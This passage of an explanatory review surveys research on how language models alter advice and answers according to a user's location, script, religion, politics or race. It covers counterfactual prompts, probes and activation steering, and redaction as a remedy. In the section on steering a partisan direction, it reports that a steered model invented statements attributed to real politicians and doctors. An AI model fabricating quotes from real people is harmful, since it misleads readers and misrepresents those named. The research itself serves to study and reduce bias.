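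| Model | Profile in the user's message | Location in the system prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

In four of the five models, the location had less effect in the system prompt than in the user's message, the opposite of what Neumann and colleagues found for group labels. Unlike Neumann and colleagues' system prompt, Col and Chan's did not tell the model to stay true to an identity. The studies used different models and measures, but the contrast makes it more likely that this instruction caused much of the effect that Neumann and colleagues attributed to position.

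Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Llama 3.1 8B then used the word as a place name in between 0.5 and 2.9 per cent of its answers, for example "in the kingdom of Unknown". A placeholder that contains no information about the user can therefore still affect an answer. Col and Chan call all of this "location leakage", which is unrelated to the leakage that remains after redaction.

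An unwanted reference to Kiribati does little harm, and for some other requests users want a local answer. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) covers recommendations of businesses in 15 US cities. For questions about what was nearby, a request from one city produced only 8 per cent of the businesses that the same request produced in another. Repeating the request in the same city reproduced 32 per cent of the businesses, so much of the variation was chance, but the rest was what users would want. When the question had nothing to do with location, Gemini's recommendations still changed slightly with the country of the user's internet connection, while ChatGPT's did not.

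### Simplified and traditional Chinese characters

Some apparent location effects may have another cause. Mainland China mainly uses simplified Chinese characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) sent identical requests in both scripts to seven Western models. Each request was "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The subjects included 582 keywords from Chinese censorship lists, 500 political prisoners, 65 other sensitive topics and, as a control, 491 ordinary nouns. The researchers sent every request ten times.

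ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China, mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese when written in simplified characters, but described camps, surveillance and genocide when written in traditional characters. Across the sensitive subjects, four of the seven models gave significantly more neutral answers to prompts in simplified characters.

The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that must follow Chinese censorship rules, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. By this measure, four models' answers were significantly more like censored text in simplified characters than in traditional ones, while the two Claude models showed the reverse pattern. The seven models together also refused more prompts in traditional characters (9,835) than in simplified ones (7,850), which does not fit a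 simple pattern of censorship.

The researchers attribute this result to censored training text. Much of the simplified Chinese on the web has passed through mainland censorship, and a model trained on it will tend to reproduce its claims and omissions. The researchers looked for 326 sites that follow Chinese censorship rules in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use for training, and found content from 325 of them. This explanation doesn't require the model to guess where the user lives. The researchers reached most of the models through an API, which lets programs send requests directly, and *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) notes that an API request carries no information about a user's location.

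Even so, a model could infer from simplified characters that the user lives in mainland China, and adapt its answer. The control nouns showed fewer differences than the sensitive subjects, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because a model tailoring its answers to a mainland reader would also change them mainly on sensitive subjects. A better test would state the location separately, for example by writing "I live in Taipei" in simplified characters. If the answers stayed close to the usual ones in that script, an inference about the user's location would be an unlikely cause. Whichever explanation is right, deleting a city's name from a message would probably leave most of this difference in place, because the script would stay the same.

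### The value of a user's time and the location of a house

Location can also affect how a model acts on a user's behalf. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had five models act as a personal assistant to a user in each of 193 countries. The user had arrived at an appointment and could get a partial refund for waiting an hour. The researchers tried 49 refunds from $1 to $25 and estimated the amount at which each model switched from declining to accepting. Averaged across models, this amount was $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. For GLM-5.2, the amounts were about $6.30 and $1.10.

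For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, average income accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation between countries. Economists often value time by what people earn, and someone on a low income may well want to accept an offer that a richer person would turn down. But if businesses learned that assistants in poor countries accept a dollar, they would have little reason to offer more. He and colleagues say there is no consensus on which behaviour is fair, and they take no position themselves. The amounts also depended on the prompt's wording. Mistral Large 3's minimum was $25 in every country under one of the three versions.

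A difference in a model's decisions is harder to defend when the two applicants live in the same area and have the same finances. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *Hidden in the Reasons*, using real US mortgage applications from 2023. They took applications for homes in neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and paired each with a copy that placed the home in a mostly white neighbourhood with similar incomes in the same metropolitan area. The copy kept the applicant's income, debts and loan, and changed only the neighbourhood's relative income and the percentage of its residents who belonged to a minority. Four small open models then approved or denied both versions in 8,373 pairs.

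Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often, by 12.0 percentage points on average and by 20.6 points for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The average gap was 8.8 points for a Llama model adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama 3.1's gap to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's to 4.6. Telling them to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap in both Llama models.

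Mistral 7B's decisions treated the two versions almost equally, but its reasons for denial differed. Among the New York pairs in which it denied both versions, it cited "Other" as the reason for 51.3 per cent of applications in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7 per cent of the copies in white ones. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in several states, although the prompt contained no information about credit. An applicant can't do much about a refusal for "Other", and US rules require lenders to give specific reasons.

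These gaps may be larger than a real lender would see. The prompts omitted credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood, and the researchers did not test the larger models that lenders are more likely to use. Stating the minority share of a neighbourhood also comes close to stating race. Deleting the two neighbourhood fields would make each pair of prompts identical and remove the gap. The experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to a street address or postcode alone. A lender can't easily withhold either from a valuation, because the house secures the loan.

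### Separating justified from unjustified location effects

Location is harder to assess than politics or religion because a place name often determines the correct answer and also suggests a person's likely income, ethnicity and religion. *MAPLE* (2026) uses questions such as which school grades count as primary school, where the answer depends on the country even if the question doesn't name one. In a demonstration in *What's the Difference?* (2025), Hispanic and Latino names became much more common in generated stories when the prompt mentioned Houston. Similarly, living in Riyadh strongly suggests a user's religion. Comparing the answers for two places therefore mixes local knowledge with assumptions about the people who live there.

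Researchers can separate the two by supplying the relevant local facts and varying them independently of the place name. Suppose an engineer asks what salary to request, and the usual pay for the post is $90,000 in Boston and $70,000 in Tulsa. The researcher writes four prompts that combine each city with each pay figure. With invented results, the suggested salaries might be:

| User's statement | Pay data: $90,000 | Pay data: $70,000 |
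|---|---|---|
| "I live in Boston" | $95,000 | $75,000 |
| "I live in Tulsa" | $90,000 | $70,000 |

An ordinary counterfactual pair would show only that the model tells the engineer in Boston to ask for $95,000 and the one in Tulsa to ask for $70,000. Changing the pay data moves the answer by $20,000 in either city, so the pay data account for $20,000 of the $25,000 difference. The remaining $5,000 comes from the name of the city.

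That $5,000 may not reflect bias, because rents and taxes differ between the cities and a model might reasonably give less weight to a pay figure that looks wrong for Tulsa. Comparing two neighbourhoods of one city, as Agarwal and colleagues did for mortgages, removes most of these explanations. It is hard to think of a good reason for a model to advise someone from a poorer district to ask the same employer for less.

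Evidence of this kind on salary advice is scarce. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) examines bias in the opening salaries that models suggest to different users, but it placed every job in Denver to keep location from affecting the results. A study of restaurant recommendations comes closer to the method. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) asked five models for ten restaurants in each of 304 US neighbourhoods, both from memory and from a list of 100 real places nearby. The list serves the same purpose as the pay data. If a model has little information about a district's restaurants, its answers from memory will be poor. If it still passes over certain kinds of restaurant when given the list, lack of local knowledge is a much weaker explanation.

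## Evidence on attributes the text implies but does not state

Many people never tell a chatbot their religion or how they vote, but their messages may still contain cues to both. The experiments so far have mostly put the attribute into the prompt. Even the political profiles that Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT, which named no party, stated views on abortion and gun rights. Implied attributes are harder to study because nobody can remove a person's background from their writing and leave everything else the same. Researchers have instead compared the answers models give after different people's real conversations and looked for traces of the attribute inside the models.

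### The same questions after different conversations

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations, averaging 3.4 turns, between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The participants reported their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, and countries of birth and residence. Some chose the subject of their conversations freely, while others were instructed to discuss their values or something controversial.

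The researchers placed each conversation before each of 534 fixed questions, as if the same user had gone on to ask it. For example, someone who had been discussing religion with a chatbot might then ask whether a two-day headache needs a doctor. The questions covered medical symptoms (102), legal rights (100), US government benefits (100), politically charged facts (132) and starting salaries (100). The right answer was not supposed to depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked the symptom questions for this. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B each received every combination, about 4.3 million prompts per model. For yes/no questions, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would answer "Yes", which let them detect small shifts. For salary questions, they recorded a single number.

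They then calculated two scores for each group. Sensitivity is the percentage of questions on a subject for which the model's answers to that group differ significantly from its answers to a reference group, such as people with no religion. Bias is a consistent difference in one direction across those questions. Suppose a model is significantly more likely to send Muslim users to a doctor for 30 of 100 symptoms, and significantly less likely for another 30. Its sensitivity is 60 per cent, but its bias may be close to zero.

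In both models, a user's religion, region of birth, region of residence or age changed the answers to at least half of the questions on some subjects. Consistent biases, however, were often small. Both models suggested lower starting salaries to non-White users than to equally qualified White users, but the largest gap was only a little over $400 a year, or half a per cent of an $80,000 salary. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor and more likely to get the conservative answer to a factual question.

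Llama and Qwen tended to have similar biases on medicine and political facts, where the correlations between their biases across groups were 0.68 and 0.81. On law the correlation was −0.52, so groups that got more favourable answers from Llama tended to get less favourable ones from Qwen. A stereotype shared by both models would not easily explain the result on law.

For medicine and law, the researchers picked the versions of each question that the model was least certain about, and uncertain answers are the easiest to change. High sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that half of all real answers would change.

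### Chance and overlapping identities

Kearney and colleagues counted a question as sensitive if the difference had a p-value below 0.05, and they describe no correction for the number of tests. If identity had no effect, about five questions in 100 would still count as sensitive for each group. Chance alone can't produce a score of 50 per cent, but it could account for a fair part of the 10 to 20 per cent they report for non-binary users.

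A correction would not solve every problem, because all the questions use the same conversations. If the Muslim participants happened to talk about more distressing subjects than the non-religious participants did, that could affect the answers to dozens of questions at once. The bias estimates have a related weakness, because they leave out the term that accounts for several answers coming from one person. The researchers dropped this term because its estimated size was often almost zero and it interfered with the calculation. If a single conversation pushes the answers to 100 salary questions in the same direction, treating those answers as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

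The study also can't separate religion and region from other attributes. The analysis of religion controlled for the type of conversation but not for age, gender, ethnicity or region. The analysis of region controlled for age and gender but deliberately not for ethnicity, since nearly all the Black participants came from Africa and nearly all the Africans were Black. A difference listed under "Africa" may therefore be a difference between ethnic groups, and one listed under "Muslim" may come from where the Muslim participants live.

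The researchers also did not check how the text revealed participants' identities. Some participants may have stated them outright, since they had been asked to discuss their values. The format was also artificial, because the models could only answer "Yes" or "No" and so could not ask follow-up questions, such as how bad a headache was.

### Conversation topics

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated most of this experiment with newer and smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B). They added 26,521 conversations from people in India and the United States. They also corrected for multiple tests and averaged each person's results before comparing groups. They recorded the answer the model gave instead of the probabilities. The earlier method would detect a rise in the probability of "Yes" from 60 to 65 per cent, but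 the newer one would not if the model always gives its likelier answer, because that answer is "Yes" both times.

Differences remained significant in 108 of 240 comparisons. They were largest on average for region, religion and ethnicity, and among the smallest for political leaning. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes/no questions, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. Individual conversations had a much larger effect, shifting the average salary by up to $20,000 and the yes/no results by up to 50 points.

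To explain such large shifts, the researchers tried to predict the models' answers from the user's demographic details and from many features of each conversation, including its topic, emotions and readability. Topic was generally the best predictor. The models suggested higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after a conversation about budgeting or looking for work. Users who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor, and the researchers have no intuitive explanation for this.

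Topics can produce differences between groups without the model recognising anyone's group, because groups talk about different things. People in Europe and the Americas discussed pets more than people elsewhere, and the models did tell them to see a doctor more often. Non-Christians talked more about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Gemma's salary suggestions show how much weight topic had compared with group:

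| Average difference between two users' suggested salaries | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added more than $170, while changing the group added at most $14. But topic explains only part of the small differences between groups. When the researchers added topic to their statistical models, the influence of demographic details fell by about 14 per cent on average. The rest may come from finer distinctions within a topic, writing style or something they did not measure.

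Neplenbroek and colleagues report that people very rarely stated their demographic details in the conversations, so redaction would have little to delete. A filter for religious and geographic terms would not change a conversation about a dog, for example. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions.

### Whether models recognise the user's group

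Neplenbroek and colleagues also used a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to predict each PRISM participant's characteristics from one conversation. It scored 58.8 for religion, on a measure that is roughly the percentage of correct predictions. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.9. Kimi scored higher than this method only for gender and English proficiency.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of cue using 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. It tested only race and gender. The table shows how often two of its models identified a user as Black when the prompt contained a cue meant to suggest that the user was Black.

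| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation with a Black user | under 2% | under 2% |

A cue can change an answer even when the model does not identify the user's group. The third model, OLMo 2 7B, never identified a user as Black from African American English, but the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Across the study, the kind of cue affected the answers more than the race it was supposed to indicate. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured.

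Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a similar gap between stated and implied identity in seven models. They tested 24 pairings of a task with one attribute (age, gender or ethnicity). When users stated the attribute in their own message, the models' answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 pairings. The answers differed significantly in nine pairings when the models saw real earlier conversations instead, and in one when they saw names in the system prompt. Identity had more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt, as Col and Chan found for countries.

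Neither study covered politics, religion or location. If those attributes behave like race and gender, experiments that state the attribute will usually exaggerate how differently a model treats people who never mention it, and may also get the direction of the difference wrong.

### Inference from longer texts

Models infer unstated attributes much better when they have more text and are told to look for clues. *SPARC* (2026) describes an early demonstration from 2024, in which language models inferred personal details from 520 real Reddit profiles that people had labelled for eight attributes. The clues can be indirect. *Beyond PII* (2025) mentions identifying a city from a distinctive landmark, which a filter for city names would miss.

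*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o to infer eight attributes, including current location and place of birth. On comments that language models had written from fictional profiles, the success rate was 87 to 89 per cent overall and 92 to 100 per cent for place of birth. These rates are generous, because an answer also counted if it gave only the correct wider area. Real people may also leave fewer clues than the fictional profiles did.

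The same researchers also tested real Reddit histories, though only for age and sex. Their program cited the posts that supported each inference, typically about 3 per cent of a user's posts. GPT-4o was right 52 per cent of the time when given only those posts, compared with 7.5 per cent when given the same number of random posts. Much of the information was therefore concentrated in a few posts, though a good deal was spread more widely.

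*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify political affiliation from 22,265 arguments by 3,511 Debate.org members who had identified themselves as Democrats or Republicans. Success was measured by F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed identifications and would be about 0.5 for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on arguments outside the politics category. On arguments about religion alone it scored 0.742, almost as high as its 0.750 on politics. Arguments about sport, music and fashion revealed much less about affiliation.

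The researchers also collected up to 100 recent comments from each of about 2,000 Reddit users. GPT-4o scored 0.606 when given a user's comments from a single non-political community. The score rose to 0.799 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses across all of a user's non-political communities. Filtering out leftover political content did not change the overall result. These users were easier to classify than most people would be, because the researchers had selected them for posting popular comments in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and ordinary voters are presumably less consistent.

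The contrast with PRISM is probably due largely to the amount of text. A hundred comments on many subjects contain much more information about their writer than a few turns about a recipe. A chatbot that remembers months of a user's conversations has an amount of text closer to the hundred comments. Even then, a model that can work out someone's politics on request may not do so when the person asks about a headache.

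### How a probe finds a partisan direction

Researchers can use probes to look for information about a writer that a model may contain but does not output when prompted for it. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes for party affiliation on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress.

This model processes text in 32 layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers, called its activations. Tam ran each tweet through the model and saved the activations at every layer for the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole tweet.

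Tam then trained a separate probe for each layer. The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(Republican) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to fit the tweet authors' known parties and leaves the language model unchanged. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b was zero. A tweet with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would have a total of 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92 that its author is a Republican.

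The probe's weights also define a direction in activation space. Moving a text's activations along this direction shifts the probe's prediction toward Republican, or toward Democratic if they are moved the opposite way.

Tam measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers and had passed 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18 it was 0.945, or 0.935 when Tam tested the probes on tweets not used to train them. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it answered correctly 64.4 per cent of the time.

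These figures are on different scales. If the scores for the two parties follow bell curves of similar width, an AUC of about 0.94 corresponds to roughly 85 per cent correct answers. The remaining gap of about 20 points is large, and Tam takes it as a sign that the model uses partisan information without reporting it. But the probe was also trained on many thousands of labelled tweets to tell the two parties in Congress apart, an advantage the model lacked. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

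### Removing and strengthening the partisan direction

To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, Tam changed the activations at layer 18 while the model completed 150 prompts. Most were the beginnings of sentences on disputed subjects, such as "Medicare for All would". Removing the direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − (ŵ · h) ŵ

ŵ is the vector of weights rescaled to a length of 1. This step removes the activations' component in the partisan direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Tam also shifted the activations towards one party or the other by 15 to 30 per cent of their length.

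The pushes clearly changed the model's answers. It called Medicare for All "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right and described it as comprehensive insurance for every American after a push to the left. Asked for the best places to move to, it recommended Oklahoma City and Omaha after a push to the right, and Austin and Portland after a push to the left. Its advice on cars and home energy did not become partisan in either direction. The model also invented statements and attributed them to real people who suited the side it was arguing for, including a congressman and several well-known doctors.

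Removing the direction worked less reliably. The model described Senator Bernie Sanders neutrally, but it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and its answers on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true. The model may have its own political lean spread throughout its weights, which would remain after removing a single direction or redacting the user's party. The probe may also have found only the strongest of several directions that represent partisanship. Finally, later layers may reconstruct the signal from other information in the activations.

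Tam gives examples of the results but does not report how many of the 150 prompts showed each effect. The probe was also trained on politicians' tweets, which are often written to promote a party and have little in common with a tenant's question about a deposit. When Tam broke the direction down into smaller features, one of the most influential responded to attacks on the government over tax collection and immigration enforcement, and another to messages about voting rights. The probe may therefore be better at detecting the parties' talking points than at detecting that someone asking for a recipe is a Republican.

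The experiment also did not compare messages from users of different parties. It shows that the partisan direction can influence what one small model writes, but not that an ordinary user's writing would activate it.

### From an implied cue to a changed answer

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, examined that link for race, gender and age. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched conversations in which the user either hinted at an identity without naming it, through cues such as foods and cultural references, or said something neutral. Each set also included conversations that stated the identity outright, for comparison. Every conversation ended with a request for five films, and the researchers measured how much the cues changed the recommendations and the activations.

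Cues that the user was Black, or a child, significantly changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues that the user was White changed none of them. Where the effect was strong, conversations that changed the activations more also tended to change the recommendations more, with a correlation of up to 0.87. In three of the models, removing the activation direction corresponding to the attribute often reduced the effect more than an instruction to ignore demographics did. That instruction occasionally increased stereotyping. However, removing the influence of one attribute while leaving that of another intact worked only for some models and attributes.

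These conversations had a cue in every user turn, and so contained far more cues than most real conversations do. That may be why the effects were clearer than in PRISM.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) examines language and country of origin as proxies for ethnicity, using sentences from real clinical notes. Some sentences stated the patient's race, while others only implied it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter or recent immigration from France. The researchers trained separate probes on the two kinds of sentence in three small open models, then identified the words that each probe's direction makes more likely. These were general terms such as "Asian" and "African" for direct statements, and places such as Russia, Vietnam and Haiti for proxies. The sets of neurons (individual units in the network) associated with the two kinds of cue overlapped only partly.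 One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, linked to "Chinese" and "Beijing", appeared in both.

When the models had to guess a patient's race from proxies alone, Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen2.5 7B made 36 errors in total and Mistral 7B made 21. The prompt allowed only White, Black or Asian as answers, with no option for insufficient information. Llama's result still shows that a model can infer the wrong group from a proxy, and any resulting bias would then affect a patient who doesn't belong to that group.

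Hu and colleagues then reversed the activity of selected neurons on the notes that the models had misclassified. Reversing the neurons linked to direct racial terms eliminated the most common wrong label in all three models. Reversing the neurons linked to proxies left some of those errors, probably because other parts of the network also respond to the same cues. The researchers did not test whether the models' use of these cues affects diagnosis or treatment. If it does, deleting every mention of race from a patient's notes might not prevent the effect, because the proxies would remain. Hospitals need to keep some of them, such as the fact that a patient needs an interpreter.

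## Experiments that redact the attribute and measure bias again

If personal details in a prompt bias a model's answers, removing them should reduce the bias. Researchers can test this by measuring the bias before and after redacting the details. Few have done so, though a company that sells redaction software was already advertising reduced bias as a benefit in 2023.

### A vendor's examples

Private AI sells PrivateGPT, a program that replaces personal details in a user's prompt with placeholders before sending it to ChatGPT, then restores the details in the reply. The company presented this as a way to reduce bias as well as protect privacy, on the theory that ChatGPT cannot stereotype people based on details it never receives.

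Private AI's evidence was a set of side-by-side examples from April 2023. Three of the prompts each described someone living in Toronto and asked for good career choices for them. Dhruv was South Asian and lived in Regent Park, Alice was Jewish and lived in Forest Hill, and Amy was Black and lived in Rexdale. According to Private AI, ChatGPT steered Dhruv towards marketing and public relations, Alice towards non-profit work, education and law, and Amy towards social work, counselling and community advocacy. When PrivateGPT masked the personal details, the answers became "considerably more neutral, yet more limited in scope".

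These examples show that masking can change an answer, but not how often it does or which detail was responsible. The three prompts differed in name, group and neighbourhood at once. ChatGPT's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and a company selling a product has a reason to publish the most striking ones.

Private AI's product page *Reduce Bias with PrivateGPT* unintentionally illustrates the problem. It describes almost the same prompt as Alice's, about a Jewish person in Forest Hill, but with the name Amy. ChatGPT suggested ten careers for Amy and referred to the person's Jewish background in eight of them. For Alice, it had opened with a disclaimer about religious discrimination and then listed options for someone living in Toronto. Read alone, the two answers would give very different impressions of how biased ChatGPT was.

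Masking also left a cue in Alice's prompt, the placeholder "[RELIGION_1]", which showed that the original mentioned a religion. ChatGPT's reply began with a promise not to make assumptions based on religion or location, so some of its neutrality may have come from this cue. Private AI acknowledges that PrivateGPT can't remove bias entirely, because it has no effect on how OpenAI trains the model.

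### Selective redaction on four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran the fullest test so far and presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing. Their method, a form of selective redaction, removes identity terms from a question unless they affect what information the answer needs. An LLM classifies each term's relevance, with instructions to keep the term if its relevance is unclear. The model being tested then answers the rewritten question.

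An optional last step adapts the answer's style to the user, for example by using simpler language for a high-school student. A check then compares the adapted version with the neutral one, and the user gets the neutral one if their meanings differ.

The researchers used 18 identities from six categories: education, religion, race, career, age and gender. The four religious identities were Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and Christian. Each prompt began "You are a helpful assistant. I am", followed by the identity and a question.

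The questions came from four benchmarks. TruthfulQA (790 questions) offers a choice between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge with ten options per question, and the researchers used a random sample of 2,500 questions. They also took 5,000 questions from AmbigQA, which requires the model to list the possible meanings of an ambiguous question and answer each one. Do-Not-Answer consists of 939 harmful requests that a model should refuse.

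Zhang and colleagues then calculated personalisation bias (PB), the average distance of each group's score from the mean, with and without redaction. They tested the open models Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. The table gives PB in percentage points for five of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | PB with identity stated | PB after redaction | Reduction |
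|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 on TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.148 | 83% |
| gpt-oss on MMLU-Pro | 4.483 | 0.252 | 94% |
| Qwen3 on AmbigQA | 0.470 | 0.131 | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 on Do-Not-Answer | 0.763 | 0.420 | 45% |
| gpt-oss on Do-Not-Answer | 0.836 | 0.552 | 34% |

Redaction lowered PB in all twelve combinations, with a reported average reduction of 66.3 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, which Zhang and colleagues released in January 2026, reported an average of 77 per cent, but it used the safety benchmark StrongReject instead of Do-Not-Answer.

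The researchers also tested a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on TruthfulQA. Its PB fell from 0.589 to 0.114, while its accuracy stayed at about 97 per cent.

### How much bias there was to remove

In most cases there was little bias to begin with, so a reduction of two-thirds is small in absolute terms. In ten of the twelve combinations, PB was below one percentage point before redaction. For Llama on TruthfulQA, PB was 0.894 points, or about seven questions out of 790, and redaction cut this to about one. Differences between particular groups could be larger, since Llama's best and worst identities on TruthfulQA were up to 3.8 points apart.

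The clear exception was gpt-oss on MMLU-Pro, where the average distance from the mean was about 112 questions out of 2,500. Part of this may be due to the researchers' limit of 512 tokens per answer. Because gpt-oss reasons step by step before it answers, it may have run out of tokens on some of the hardest questions. If some identities led it to reason for longer, its scores for those identities would have fallen more. The paper does not examine this possibility.

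Each result also comes from a single run. Random variation tends to push PB above zero, so some of the bias measured before and after redaction may be due to chance. Repeating the experiment several times would show how much. Chance matters most for the smallest values, where a handful of answers can change the result.

The design of the prompts also made redaction likely to succeed. The researchers had inserted the identity as a separate sentence, so deleting that sentence almost restored the original question. This made the 18 prompts nearly identical and left a model little basis for treating the 18 users differently. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the software can find and remove the inserted sentence without damaging the question.

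After redaction, Llama scored about as well as it did when the researchers had never added an identity. It scored 80.5 per cent on TruthfulQA after redaction and 80.3 per cent without an added identity. The scores were similarly close on AmbigQA (26.0 and 25.7) and Do-Not-Answer (94.1 and 93.9). On MMLU-Pro, Llama scored one point lower after redaction, at 49.1 per cent. The remaining bias came partly from the relevance check, which occasionally kept an irrelevant term or dropped a necessary one.

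Zhang and colleagues tested whether their method depended on the template they used to state a user's identity. The method reduced Llama's PB on TruthfulQA from 0.897 to 0.335 when they described users in the form "a person of gender female", and reduced PB from 1.347 to 0.381 when they told the model whom it was talking to. When they combined attributes, as in "a middle-aged Muslim", it reduced Qwen3's PB on all four benchmarks, for example from 0.712 to 0.169 on TruthfulQA.

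For a more realistic test, the researchers took three phrases from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and measured how much each changed Llama's accuracy compared with stating no identity. "I was born in 1985" changed it by 2.07 points before redaction and 0.08 after. The effects of the other two phrases, about being a father and interning at a company, also shrank considerably. But the researchers attached these phrases to TruthfulQA questions, so the personal detail was still easy to separate from the request. In a real message about a family dispute, the user might refer to being a father in every sentence.

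Redaction reduced PB in each of the six categories the researchers measured, including religion. They did not test political affiliation or location. They also used only questions with objectively right answers and requests that a model should refuse, so the results have little bearing on the differences in emphasis that Cen and colleagues found when users stated a party.

### Stable knowledge, different answers

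Zhang and colleagues used a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to compare two possible explanations for why a sentence about the user's religion or education can change the answer to a factual question. The sentence may disrupt the model's internal representation of the facts, or the representation may stay the same while the model gives a different answer.

They trained the probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. For each of the 18 identities, they then averaged the probe's accuracy over the ten best heads. This average was between 86 and 87 per cent for every identity, whereas the accuracy of the model's own answers varied by up to 3.8 points.

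The researchers compared the probe and the answers using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was 0.33 per cent for the probe and 1.12 per cent for the answers. They concluded that stating an identity affects which answer the model gives but leaves its factual knowledge intact.

This would explain why redaction can work without retraining. If the model still has the information needed for the right answer, removing the distracting attribute may be enough to elicit it. The finding is also consistent with other remedies that act on the answer, such as instructions to disregard the user's identity.

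The comparison is suggestive, but the probe's accuracy is averaged over ten heads, which smooths out random variation, while the model gives only one answer to each question. The probe would therefore look somewhat steadier even if identity affected both equally. As with Tam's partisan probe, the result also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes its answer.

### Telling the model to ignore identity

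An instruction to ignore the user's identity is easier to apply than redaction, because it needs no extra software and leaves the message unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions. The simplest was a system prompt that told the model to answer "without using or assuming any user identity, demographics, or persona". The second had the model answer and then revise its answer to remove bias. The third, called dual-direction prompting, directed the model towards facts that don't depend on anyone's social group.

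These methods often helped, but not reliably. The simple instruction raised PB in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, revision raised it in three and dual-direction prompting in two, though one of those two increases was only 0.001. The worst results came from Do-Not-Answer, where the measure was how consistently a model refused harmful requests from different users:

| PB on Do-Not-Answer | Llama 3.3 | gpt-oss | Qwen3 |
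|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 0.763 | 0.836 | 0.982 |
| Simple instruction | 0.860 | 1.476 | 1.325 |
| Revising the answer | 2.072 | 1.203 | 0.693 |
| Dual-direction prompting | 1.684 | 0.805 | 0.887 |
| Redaction | 0.420 | 0.552 | 0.548 |

Redaction had the lowest PB in all twelve combinations, but other methods did better in a few of the additional tests. The simple instruction did slightly better for "I was born in 1985", and for users with combined identities on Do-Not-Answer. Dual-direction prompting did better when the prompt used the form "a person of gender female". These margins were all about a tenth of a percentage point or less, which is too small to mean much in a single run.

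Other experiments also suggest that instructions to ignore an attribute have unpredictable effects. When Agarwal and colleagues told models to ignore the neighbourhood in a mortgage application, one model's gap roughly halved and another's grew slightly.

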